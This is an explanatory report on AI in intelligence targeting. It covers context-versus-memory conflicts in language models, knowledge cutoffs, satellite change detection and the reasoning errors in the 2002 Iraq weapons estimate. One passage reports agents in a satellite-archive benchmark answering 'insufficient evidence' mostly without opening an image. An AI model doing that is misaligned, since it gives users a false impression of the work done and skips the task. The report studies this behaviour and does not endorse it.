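An analyst may have the opposite problem, where the model has learned that the hall is a workshop but a new report calls it a clinic. Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that the model will usually follow the report, but earlier experiments had different results.

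*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tries to explain why models sometimes follow the text they are given and sometimes keep to what they have learned. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in a passage with another name, and models kept to what they had learned in 47% of cases. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages that supported a different answer, and the models followed the text in 96% of cases. The 2026 paper attributes the difference to the quality of the text, because swapping a name leaves a passage slightly incoherent and models are more likely to follow a coherent one.

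A report's coherence has little to do with its age. An old intelligence report can be well written, and a correct new one may consist of five words from an informant. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models performed worse when a text conflicted with their memory. They drifted towards memory when they were supposed to use the text, and towards the text when they were supposed to use memory. *Three Regimes* cites a similar result from Sun and colleagues for GPT-5.2, whose accuracy on questions about its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it also received plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

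A new report can influence the model only if the search finds it. A model that searched only the target database would not have received the 2019 note about the school in Minab.

### Whether models know their own cutoff

A model's answer about how recent its knowledge is can't be relied on. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared the cutoff dates developers stated with the dates their models gave when asked. Anthropic stated January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, but the model gave April 2024. For Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic stated August 2023 and the model gave 2021.

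The developer's stated cutoff date is a better guide, but an imperfect one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past that date. Its knowledge can't extend past the release date unless the developer adds newer information to the instructions that accompany every conversation.

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly measured when models' knowledge ends. It used 2,226 American facts with dates from 1999 to 2026, such as inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Each model had to choose the right value from a short list, and in a separate question it had to choose a value together with a statement that it knew the answer or was guessing. To measure accuracy, the researchers left out the prices and other figures that a model could get right by repeating last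 month's value, which left 1,340 facts. They kept all the interest-rate decisions but scored them so that a model that always chose the most common one, "unchanged", would get only a third of the marks. Random guessing would score about 27% overall.

GPT-5's accuracy dropped for facts dated after the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff. It chose the right value for 76% of the facts but marked only 38% as known, and 61% of its marked guesses were correct. Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, marked facts as known up to early 2023, although its accuracy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021. Its developer states a cutoff of December 2023. An analyst who relied on any cutoff later than mid-2021 for that model would have accepted guesses as knowledge.

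Telling a model to answer as if it were an earlier date does not remove its knowledge of later events. With that instruction, the share of facts that GPT-5 claimed to know in advance fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%.

This affects any test of whether AI would have caught the Minab error. News of the strike has been public since 28 February 2026, so a model with a later cutoff may have learned that the building was a school. Investigators who gave such a model the old files and told it to assume that the date was 27 February would be repeating Fischhoff's hindsight experiment on a model. They would need a model with no internet access whose knowledge demonstrably ended before the strike.

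A knowledge cutoff measured on share prices is only a rough guide to a model's knowledge of buildings, because financial facts appear in far more documents than a building in a small Iranian town does.

### Comparing two satellite images

Change detection avoids the problem of old text by comparing two images of the same place. Specialist programs mark the areas that differ, and researchers usually score them with a figure called F1. It combines precision, the share of reported changes that are real, with recall, the share of real changes that the program finds:

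F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 85% means that the program misses 15% of the changed area and that 15% of the area it marks has not changed.

*UniBuild* (2026) reached that score on LEVIR-CD, a standard set of image pairs in which each pixel covers half a metre. The program outlines the buildings in each image separately, then compares the outlines. The result is impressive because the program was not trained to detect change.

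Change detectors can score much lower in unfamiliar places. *Remote Sensing Change Detection via Weak Temporal Supervision* (Bou, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector that scored 77.7% on French aerial photographs similar to its training images, 49% on LEVIR-CD and 4% on S2Looking, a set of oblique satellite views. The paper's own method scored 68.7% on the French photographs and 13.6% on S2Looking. No method tested exceeded 29.2% on satellite images of French sites with pixels 1.5 metres wide. Shadows and seasons also alter an image without any change on the ground, and in about 30% of the French training pairs, the two images were taken at times of year two or more months apart.

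In *UrbanCDNet* (2026), a test on Korean cities, changes were hardest to find when the changed buildings filled only a small part of the image. Over half of the test images had less than 5% change. *Multi-Modal Building Change Detection for Large-Scale Small Changes* (2026) reports that many other test sets are easier than real work because their makers deliberately chose images with a lot of change.

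### Changes that did not happen

General vision-language models can describe a change in words, but some often report changes that didn't happen. *RSRCC* (Kazoom, Gigi and colleagues, 2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about particular changes between two satellite images. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 70% of cases where something had changed but in only 39% where nothing had, which is worse than chance. Its overall score of 68% barely reflects this weakness because, judging by these scores, only about one question in twenty concerned an unchanged scene.

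A planner's list has the opposite mix. Among 1,000 sites with a yearly change rate of 2%, 20 change and 980 do not. At Gemini's rates, the model would flag 14 of the 20 and about 597 of the 980, so only 2.3% of its alerts would be real. The likelihood ratio of an alert is 0.70 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.15, so an alert barely raises the odds that a site has changed. The unchanged scenes in the test may have been unusually difficult, since the pipeline that built it looked for places that software tends to mistake for changes. The model dates from 2025, and its rates should not be applied to newer models, but they show why anyone buying such a system should ask for its false-alarm rate on unchanged sites.

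A specialist model did much better on a simpler test. In *From Coordinates to Candidate Regions* (2026), researchers gave it 1,929 pairs of identical images, and it marked no change in any of them. Real pairs, taken at different times, are harder because an unchanged building looks different when the sunlight changes.

Current agents can work with whole archives of images. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve agents, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 models, on satellite records of 56 sites going back as far as 1984. The agents had programming tools, and an answer counted only if the agent got it right three times. The six best agents scored 92% on questions they could answer by calculating from values in the record, such as trends in greenness, but 61% when they had to map a change from the images themselves.

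On 41 questions about what had happened on the ground, three of the OpenAI models answered "insufficient evidence" in 46% to 67% of their runs, mostly without opening an image. When they gave a different answer, they were right in 85% to 98% of runs. A user who sees "insufficient evidence" may therefore wrongly assume that the model examined the images.

The researchers also altered one satellite's data, as if its sensor had drifted, and left the other satellites' data unchanged. Of the answers that had been right, 53.5% became wrong. The agents could have found the fault by comparing satellites, but they blamed the instrument in only 3.5% of the wrong runs. In a control test, the researchers removed a few images at random, and 12% of answers changed. Most of the satellite images are too coarse to show what a single building is for, but an agent that mistakes a sensor fault for drought or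 land clearing could make a similar mistake with a shadow beside a wall.

### Would AI have noticed the school?

Albergotti's claim that AI would have been unlikely to make the Minab error depends on several predictions. Software would have had to compare the right images, detect the change, and produce an alert that someone could distinguish from the others. A person or model would then have had to work out that the building was a school.

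The school building was already standing when it was part of the base, so a program that compares building outlines, as UniBuild does, could have correctly reported that the building had not changed. The signs of its new use were mostly around it: the new wall, entrances and sports field and, according to Just Security, the removal of watchtowers. A program that looks for any difference between images would probably have marked some of these. But many other military sites also gain fences and lose towers over ten years, so the alert would have been one among many.

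None of these experiments tested a building that kept its walls and roof but changed its use, so they do not show whether AI would have noticed the school. Still, software that routinely compared old and new images of every target might have put Minab on a list for closer examination. Albergotti's suggestion of an internet search is more convincing, because information about the school had been online for years and a search could have directly revealed what the building was used for.

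According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September 2026 summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, but it cannot correct the authoritative databases. Keeping a person in charge of corrections is sensible given the false-alarm rates above, but that person needs a deadline. Otherwise, the old entry will remain in use while the alert waits in a queue.

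### Dating facts and requiring a fresh observation

Every fact in a record needs its own date. A new photograph may confirm that a hall is still standing at its recorded coordinates without showing who uses it, so only the date for the location should change, not the date for the hall's function.

A record must also keep the date of observation separate from the date of entry. The "date of last information" in the American standards is a date of entry, so it can make an old observation look recent. The following example, with invented dates, shows how an entry for the hall could avoid this.

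| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Army truck workshop |
| Date of observation | 12 May 2020, from an image of army trucks in the yard |
| Date of entry | 3 July 2020 |
| Last review | 9 February 2025, no new observation |
| Expiry date | 12 August 2020 |

Someone who saw only the review date would think the information was from 2025. A reviewer should never change the observation date, and an analyst who copies the entry into another database should copy that date too. In the Minab case, The Decoder reported that repeated reviews had left the wrong entry in place.

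The expiry date in the example comes from the ageing formula. If 2% of sites change each year and a planner accepts a 0.5% chance that this one has changed since the last observation, the longest acceptable age is:

ln(0.995) ÷ ln(0.98) = 0.25 years, or about three months

In a list of 1,000 such targets, that would still leave about five wrong entries. Reducing the chance of a wrong entry to 0.1% means checking each target again within 18 days. In wartime the interval should be shorter, because families move into schools and hospitals move into any building left standing.

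After the expiry date, nobody should act on the entry without a fresh observation. The US military already had a weaker version of this rule. Völkerrechtsblog, citing The New York Times, reports that when target information is outdated, officers are expected to check it against data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency before a strike. That rule works only if someone recognises that the information is outdated. With a printed expiry date, officers do not have to make that judgement under pressure.

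The observation must also be able to show whether the hall's function has changed. A photograph of the roof taken this morning would look the same whether the hall was a workshop or a clinic, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not reset the date for the hall's function. A picture of the gate at midday, a local business listing or a call to someone who lives in the town would be more useful. If none of these is available in time, the planner can leave the building off the day's list, or a commander can accept the risk in writing, with the true age of the information on the same page.

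## Weighing evidence against expectation: the estimates of Iraq's weapons, 2002–2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told their government that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. All three judgements turned out to be wrong. The analysts had some recent evidence, including new satellite photographs, samples of metal tubes that Iraq had tried to import, and about a hundred reports from one informant. Most of their mistakes came from fitting this evidence to what they already believed.

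The judgements appeared in a National Intelligence Estimate, which sets out the agencies' joint view of a question. Estimates usually take several months, but senators wanted this one before a vote on the use of force, and the agencies finished it in about three weeks. Two official inquiries later examined how the agencies had produced it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) drew on interviews with more than 200 people. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), from a commission appointed by President George W. Bush and led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, compared the estimate with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched the country after the invasion.

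| Subject | What the agencies judged in October 2002 | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq had restarted its programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade (moderate confidence) | Iraq had not tried to rebuild the programme after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons, and mobile plants for making more (high confidence) | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991–92; no sign of mobile plants |
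| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 tonnes | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; no credible sign of later production |
| Drones | Iraq probably meant to spread biological agents with them | Iraq had developed them for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
| Missiles | Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit, and a few dozen hidden Scuds | Right about the range limit, wrong about the Scuds |

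Analysts had good reasons for their strong expectation that Iraq had banned weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. In 1990 the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered a much larger nuclear programme than any of them had suspected. In 1995 Iraq admitted making about 30,000 litres of biological agents. It had repeatedly lied to UN inspectors, who left in 1998. Even so, the agencies were fairly cautious until about 2000. They wrote that Iraq could have biological weapons, and as late as 2001 they saw no evidence of large-scale chemical production.

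### Tanker trucks and a chain of inferences

The claim that Iraq was making chemical weapons again came mainly from satellite images. From March 2002, analysts saw trucks carrying material to and from ammunition depots. The trucks included "Samarra-type" tankers, distinctive vehicles that had regularly accompanied chemical shipments in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War. Analysts concluded from the tankers and other signs, such as unusual security and freshly levelled soil, that some of the trucks at about 11 sites were moving chemical munitions.

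According to the WMD Commission's reconstruction, analysts identified the vehicles as Samarra-type tankers and therefore inferred that the shipments were chemical. Because there were so many shipments, they concluded that Iraq had already supplied chemical weapons to its forces. From this they concluded that Iraq must have restarted production within the past year.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of these four inferences is 80% likely to be true if the ones before it are true. The probability that the whole chain holds is:

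0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41, or 41%

Iraq might still have been making chemical weapons if the chain of inference failed, but analysts would have needed other evidence to conclude that it was. An analyst who treats each step that is 80% likely as certain will end up certain of the conclusion. The WMD Commission called this "layering" and found that the agencies had not carried the doubts about each step into the next.

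The second inference was the weakest. Analysts knew that chemical shipments had often involved these tankers, but they also needed to know how often the tankers appeared at depots that held no chemical weapons. If most ammunition depots kept a tanker for water or firefighting, seeing one would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Little else supported the conclusion. One defector claimed Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts recognised this as absurd but rated his reporting "moderately credible" and used another of his claims in the estimate. A second informant said a castor-oil factory could help make sarin, a nerve agent. Castor beans yield ricin, a different poison, so analysts assumed the factory could produce both.

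Some chemical weapons analysts had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a programme. A senior analyst told the WMD Commission that they changed their minds after reports of hidden biological laboratories, because they thought a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. They did not know that those reports came almost entirely from one man.

### More photographs mistaken for more trucks

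Even the increase in activity may not have been real. The number of satellite images of suspected Iraqi weapons sites more than doubled between 2001 and 2002, with a large expansion in March 2002, the month analysts began to notice more shipments. The analysts had not been told how much the coverage had changed.

The number of sightings depends on how often the satellite looks:

expected sightings = number of photographs × chance that a tanker is there

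If a tanker visits an Iraqi depot on one day in five, a satellite that photographs the depot on 5 days in a month will catch the tanker about once. If the satellite photographs the depot on 20 days the next month, it will catch the tanker about four times, even though the Iraqis have changed nothing. An analyst who compares sightings per photograph gets about 20% in both months and sees no increase in activity.

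This correction works only if there are enough earlier photographs. Satellites had not regularly covered some of the depots before 2002, including al-Musayyib, which became one of the most important sites in the argument. Analysts therefore had no record of normal activity at these depots to compare with the new images. The WMD Commission concluded that the extra coverage may have caused at least part of the apparent increase, but could not say how much.

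The satellites were photographing these places because a study in 2000 had recommended more attention to suspected weapons sites. Suspicion led to more photographs and so to more sightings of trucks, which analysts took as support for the suspicion.

### Powell's photographs of al-Musayyib

On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the UN Security Council. One of his satellite images showed al-Musayyib, a site he said Iraq had used for at least three years to move chemical weapons from factories to the field. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared his remarks with the reports behind them and found that the images showed possible shipments only in the spring of 2002.

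Powell also said that a human source had confirmed the movement of chemical weapons at the time of the photograph. The source had described possible shipments between early August and early November 2002, months after the activity in the images, so this was weaker support than a report about the same event. Powell's third claim was that the Iraqis had scraped away the topsoil to hide traces of chemicals. The imagery report said this was possible, but also that such levelling was a common fire precaution at ammunition depots.

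After the invasion, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency re-examined the al-Musayyib images using ground inspections and interviews with the site's former commanders, and concluded that the images showed ordinary maintenance and supply work. The agency needed this other evidence because the images alone could neither prove nor disprove that the trucks carried chemical weapons. The Iraq Survey Group inspected in depth the two of the 11 suspect sites that had shown the strongest signs before the war, and found no chemical munitions. One man interviewed after the war said the unusual security was connected with odd jobs around the depot.

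Imagery analysts had also disagreed among themselves about activity in November 2002 at the Amiriyah Serum and Vaccine Institute, which the estimate had linked to biological weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that their agency should have told Powell about the disagreement.

### Aluminium tubes for centrifuges or rockets

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of 7075-T6, a strong aluminium alloy, and obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. Rocket casings and the rotors of gas centrifuges are both tubes. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate out the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought the tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which has the government's main experts on nuclear technology, thought they were more likely for rockets. The State Department's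 intelligence bureau agreed, as did the International Atomic Energy Agency after its inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002.

The case for rockets was strong. In 1996 Iraq had told inspectors about a rocket called the Nasser 81, which used tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness. Manufacturers in Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries also used this alloy in rockets.

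The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center nevertheless told other agencies that the tubes were very unlikely to be rocket casings. Its view carried weight because it was supposed to have the experts on conventional weapons. Its two main rocket analysts later admitted that they had not known the Nasser 81's dimensions, which the Department of Energy had published in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket on which the Iraqis had based theirs. According to the WMD Commission, the CIA refused in early September 2002, on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

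It was harder to tell whether the tubes would suit a centrifuge. Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory showed that Iraq could enrich uranium with rotors of this diameter, but not efficiently. A prototype with carbon-fibre rotors that Iraq had built before the Gulf War could do four to five times as much enrichment work. With the aluminium tubes, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make enough material for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, far more than any country secretly seeking a bomb had operated.

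The Department of Energy also thought the tube walls were too thick. The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could and had once worked on centrifuges with thick aluminium rotors. The department pointed out that none of those older designs had ever worked beyond a pilot plant.

The CIA then hired contractors to test whether the tubes could survive the necessary speeds. An initial test reportedly reached 60,000 revolutions per minute. Further tests in January 2003 seemed to show that the tubes were too weak, but the CIA questioned the method and the contractors supplied corrected figures. The CIA said these figures supported speeds of 90,000 revolutions per minute, but the Department of Energy was not persuaded.

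Two other arguments that the tubes were meant for centrifuges were also weak. The estimate treated a price of up to $17.50 per tube as suspiciously high, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for tubes with less demanding specifications. Iraq's tolerances, the limits on how far each tube could depart from its specified size, seemed too strict for rockets. But they were looser than those Iraq had used for centrifuges in the past, and Iraq would have had to modify the finished tubes to use them in centrifuges.

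All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges. This had too much influence on the argument, since Iraq could have bought tubes usable in centrifuges for something else. Analysts needed to compare how likely Iraq was to order these tubes for rockets with how likely it was to order them for centrifuges. Suppose there was a 50% chance that a rocket programme would order this alloy in these dimensions, and a 5% chance that a centrifuge programme would. The likelihood ratio for centrifuges is then 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1. An analyst who began at 80% for centrifuges, or odds of 4 to 1, should end at 0.4 to 1, or about 29%. These percentages are invented, but the tubes did match those of the Nasser 81 rocket, and analysts could have checked this.

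The Iraq Survey Group concluded that rockets best explained Iraq's purchase of the tubes, although a few details remained odd. For example, shortly before the war, Iraq was accepting lower-quality local tubes for its rockets while still trying to import the expensive ones. The investigators attributed this mostly to bureaucratic inefficiency and to engineers' fear of their superiors.

The way the agencies combined their views made the nuclear judgement look stronger than it was. Only the State Department's bureau rejected the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. The CIA and the DIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The Department of Energy dismissed the tubes as evidence but accepted the conclusion for other reasons, including reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. Those reports were based on forged documents, one of which mentioned "Wednesday,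 July 7, 2000", a date that fell on a Friday. A reader who saw that most agencies agreed could not easily tell that they disagreed about the reasons. If the Department of Energy was right about the tubes, and the CIA and the DIA were right that the other evidence was not enough, the conclusion was unsupported.

### Curveball and the sources that seemed to confirm him

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum abroad and told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq had built biological weapons plants on trailers. The service would not let Americans question him, but it shared what he said with the DIA, which distributed almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The DIA's officers saw themselves only as a "conduit" and did not try to check whether he was reliable. They left that to analysts, who could judge whether his story was technically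 plausible but could not find out whether he had been where he claimed.

The estimate attributed the mobile plants to multiple sources. Besides Curveball, there were three, who each supplied one report. One of them recanted in October 2003. The DIA had declared another a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, so analysts used it again in July 2002, in the October estimate and in Powell's speech.

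If these men had been independent and honest, their agreement would have been strong evidence. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that the plants exist, then receives a report that is four times as likely if they exist as if they don't. The odds rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Three such independent reports would raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or over 98%. But if all three reports come from one man repeating himself, the probability is still about 80%. An analyst who counted ten reports from that one man as independent would reach odds of more than a million to one.

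Analysts could easily mistake several reports from one source for independent confirmation. Most CIA reports did not show whether a series came from one informant or several, and friendly foreign services shared reports without naming their sources. The WMD Commission thought this helped explain why so many Western services agreed about Iraq. Frequent articles on one topic in the president's daily briefing similarly gave an impression of accumulating evidence, even when they came from the same source.

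Doubts about an informant's honesty should also reduce the weight of each report. Suppose an honest informant would report the plants 80% of the time if they existed and 20% of the time if they did not, while a liar would report them 80% of the time either way. If there is a 50% chance that the informant is a liar, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to:

0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1.6

From even odds, one report now gives about 62% instead of 80%.

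There were several reasons to doubt Curveball. When an American official met him for a medical check in May 2000, he appeared hung over and spoke excellent English, though his handlers had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service warned that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was still inclined to believe much of what he said. Satellite images from 2001 showed a wall across the route that he said the trailers took. Analysts discounted the wall because the rest of his story seemed plausible, and speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to deceive American satellites.

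In late 2002 the head of a CIA operations division had lunch with a representative of the service handling Curveball. According to the division head, the representative called Curveball "crazy" and worried that he was making things up. The division's doubts led to a heated meeting on 19 December, at which an analyst defended Curveball's reports as detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. An operations officer replied that the supposed confirmation showed only that Curveball had been to a particular place, and that he could have found some of his other information in published material.

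The analyst won the argument, and the reports went into Powell's speech. The division head later said he had warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and had mentioned the problem to its director, George Tenet, the night before the speech. Both men denied it. The WMD Commission was confident that some doubts had reached McLaughlin, but found no evidence that CIA leaders had passed them on to Powell.

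In the spring of 2003, coalition forces found two trailers in Iraq. Curveball looked at photographs of them and said that some parts resembled those in the mobile plants. That May, the CIA cited the trailers as evidence of a hidden biological programme. This was close to circular, since the trailers were supposed to confirm Curveball's story and he was helping to identify them. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers almost certainly produced hydrogen and could not have been part of a biological weapons programme.

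Investigators also learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. Travel records showed that he was abroad in 1998 when, by his account, he was present at an accident that killed 12 workers. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The CIA withdrew his reports two months later.

### When a failed search counted as evidence of hiding

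Analysts repeatedly treated a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. A CIA memorandum on the mobile plants said that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM", the UN inspection body, "indicate they are well hidden". The published *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) said that the agencies were "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts because of its deception. On this reasoning, the real programmes were probably larger than the evidence showed.

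A failed search cannot by itself make hidden weapons more likely. If there are no weapons, an honest search will always find none. If there are weapons, it will miss them at most 100% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of weapons to no weapons is never above 1. An analyst who is 90% sure that weapons exist has odds of 9 to 1. If a search would miss hidden weapons 60% of the time, one failed search lowers those odds to 5.4 to 1, or 84%, and three independent failed searches lower them to about 1.9 to 1, or 66%.

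Iraq's record of deception does matter to this calculation. If Iraq hid its weapons so well that a search would miss them 95% of the time, one failed search lowers a 90% probability that they exist by less than a percentage point. Analysts could reasonably have said that they learned very little from the searches, but they went further and counted the failures as evidence for their theory.

Analysts also required much stronger evidence to conclude that Iraq had no weapons programmes than to conclude that it had them. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the WMD Commission that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. Several informants said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons left, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss this as disinformation. When Iraq said that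 the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called it a cover story. Iraq might well have said this to hide a nuclear programme, but it would also have said it if the tubes were for rockets.

Inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no evidence of biological weapons work at Amiriyah. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, American analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience in dealing with Iraqi deception.

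### Jervis and the commission on what was reasonable

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, reviewed the official inquiries in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006). He argued that the central inference, that Iraq had active weapons programmes, was reasonable on the evidence. Iraq had hidden such programmes before, and it was hard to see why Saddam Hussein would obstruct inspectors and endure years of sanctions if he had nothing left to hide. Jervis thought the agencies' main fault was being too certain, and that better analysis would have made them less so but probably would not have led them to the opposite conclusion. He also criticised the inquiries for relying too much on hindsight.

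The WMD Commission conceded much of this, calling the starting hypothesis "not unreasonable" and acknowledging that few people in Iraq knew the truth. Saddam had destroyed his weapons in secret while trying to keep Iran and others unsure whether he still had them. His generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that there were none, and some apparently continued to believe in a hidden reserve. An American source close to him might have been just as mistaken.

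But the WMD Commission found that the agencies "could and should have come much closer" to the truth. In 12 years they had not produced one paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. The senior intelligence officer for the region said such a paper would have been very hard to publish, even as an exercise in arguing the other side. The commission doubted that such a paper would have led analysts to the right answer, but thought it would have made them less ready to accept weak evidence and would have warned policymakers that the weapons might have been destroyed.

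Jervis's argument works better for some weapons than for others. Without the tankers, analysts would probably have stayed with their earlier view that Iraq might have 10 to 100 tonnes of chemical agents and could restart production. Without Curveball, they would have had much less reason to go beyond saying that Iraq could have biological weapons. Both judgements would still have tended towards the wrong conclusion, but with much more doubt. An accurate comparison with the Nasser 81, however, would have removed the evidence that the CIA and the DIA considered essential to the nuclear judgement, so by their own reasoning they should have rejected that judgement rather than just expressed more doubt about it.

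The inquiries largely agreed with Jervis about the analysts' certainty. The Senate Intelligence Committee accepted that analysts could reasonably think Iraq had kept some weapons, but criticised them for presenting their judgements as facts. The figure of 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents depended largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts and on what its factories could have made. The estimate stated that there was "little specific information" on the stockpile, but did not make clear how much of the figure was inference.

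The public version was even more confident. The classified text began, "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, published in October 2002, dropped the words "We judge that". The Australian Parliament's appendix *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks this and the other wording that the public did not see. The WMD Commission traced the lost caveats to an attempt to reconcile two papers that officials had drafted separately.

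### The dispute over political pressure

Both inquiries looked for evidence that political pressure had changed a judgement and found none, although many critics believed that the Bush administration had pushed the agencies towards the answer it wanted. A CIA ombudsman who held confidential interviews reached the same conclusion as the inquiries, and the analysts whom the WMD Commission questioned all denied altering their views. The officials in charge of the estimate said policymakers had pressed them only about the deadline. The timing also counts against a purely political explanation, since Curveball's reports had begun to raise the assessment of Iraq's biological weapons in 2000, before Bush took office.

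The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the sudden shift in 2002 from earlier assessments to the October estimate suggested undue influence, but did not prove it. The WMD Commission itself recorded that analysts expected a war and leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. A Department of Energy analyst denied any pressure but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

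On the day before Powell's speech, the official who had met Curveball in 2000 sent a warning about him to the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force. The deputy chief replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". He later told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he got this impression from newspapers and that nobody had pressed him to change anything. That may be true, but an official who thinks the decision is already made has less reason to challenge a source, even without pressure.

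Interviews are good at detecting orders and threats but less good at detecting a gradual shift in what people feel able to say, because those affected may not notice the shift or may not want to admit it. The evidence makes a direct instruction to falsify the estimate unlikely, but the expectation of war may still have made weak evidence easier to accept.

The WMD Commission said it had no authority to investigate the separate question of how politicians used the intelligence, according to SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. The Senate committee did investigate this in a later inquiry, completed in June 2008. It found that intelligence available at the time did not support several of the administration's specific claims about Iraqi weapons, according to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*.

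The clearest cases of pressure came from inside the CIA, after the invasion. An analyst who had investigated Curveball's background in Iraq argued in late 2003 that Curveball was a fabricator. The analyst told the WMD Commission that his office director accused him of "making waves", and that he was later asked to leave the CIA's weapons centre. A colleague who wanted to publish a new assessment of Iraq's chemical weapons also had to leave.

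## Testing whether a model follows the evidence or its expectation

The analysts who expected to find weapons in Iraq could explain to an inquiry why they expected them. A vision-language model also has expectations, but they come from its training and nobody has a list of them.

Training uses huge numbers of images with text to adjust a model's internal settings so that it assigns more probability to the right words. If 95% of the kitchens in those images have a sink, "sink" is a good guess for any kitchen, whatever the picture shows. *HII-DPO* (2026) describes models that still reported objects after researchers had removed them from an image, because the rest of the scene suggested them. It attributes this partly to how often such scenes and objects occur together in training data.

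These priors are useful when an object is blurred or half hidden, but they are hard to detect in ordinary use. If 98 out of 100 buildings that look like truck workshops are truck workshops, a model that always answers "workshop" is right 98% of the time and wrong about every exception. A test of ordinary cases cannot distinguish it from a model that uses the details of each picture. Researchers therefore alter something familiar and check whether the model's answer changes.

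### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of animals and a stripe to the Adidas logo. They also altered flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and grids of shapes. They asked five leading models neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. They averaged 17% accuracy on the altered pictures, and 76% of their answers there were the familiar but wrong answer. Their average accuracy on altered pictures of animals was 2%.

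Poor counting or unclear pictures might have explained this, so the researchers also tested 78 people on the animals. People who saw each picture for two seconds answered correctly for about 94% of the altered ones. When the time was cut to a fifth of a second, accuracy was about 50%, and 34% of answers gave the usual number of legs. People who get only a glimpse make the same kind of error as the models, though less often.

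Another experiment examined where a small model lost the information. Researchers trained a simple classifier using only the numerical codes that the model derives from each image, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals 95% of the time. The complete model almost always answered "four" and was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The classifier had an advantage because it had learned from 5,598 examples of this task. Still, the codes evidently contained information about the extra leg, but it had little effect on the model's answer.

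A sharper picture may not correct this kind of error. When the researchers increased the width of the images from 384 to 1,152 pixels, average accuracy rose only from 15% to 18%. Resolution can matter much more in satellite images, where the decisive detail may be only a few pixels wide.

The grids most resemble a planner's problem. The researchers invented them, so the models could not have memorised them. One cell in each grid broke a regular pattern. The models were right about that cell 22% of the time, and over half of their wrong answers matched what the surrounding pattern predicted. A model's expectations can therefore come from the rest of the picture as well as from training. A model could misread a school surrounded by naval base buildings in the same way, though nobody has shown that one misread the school in Minab.

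### What newer models score

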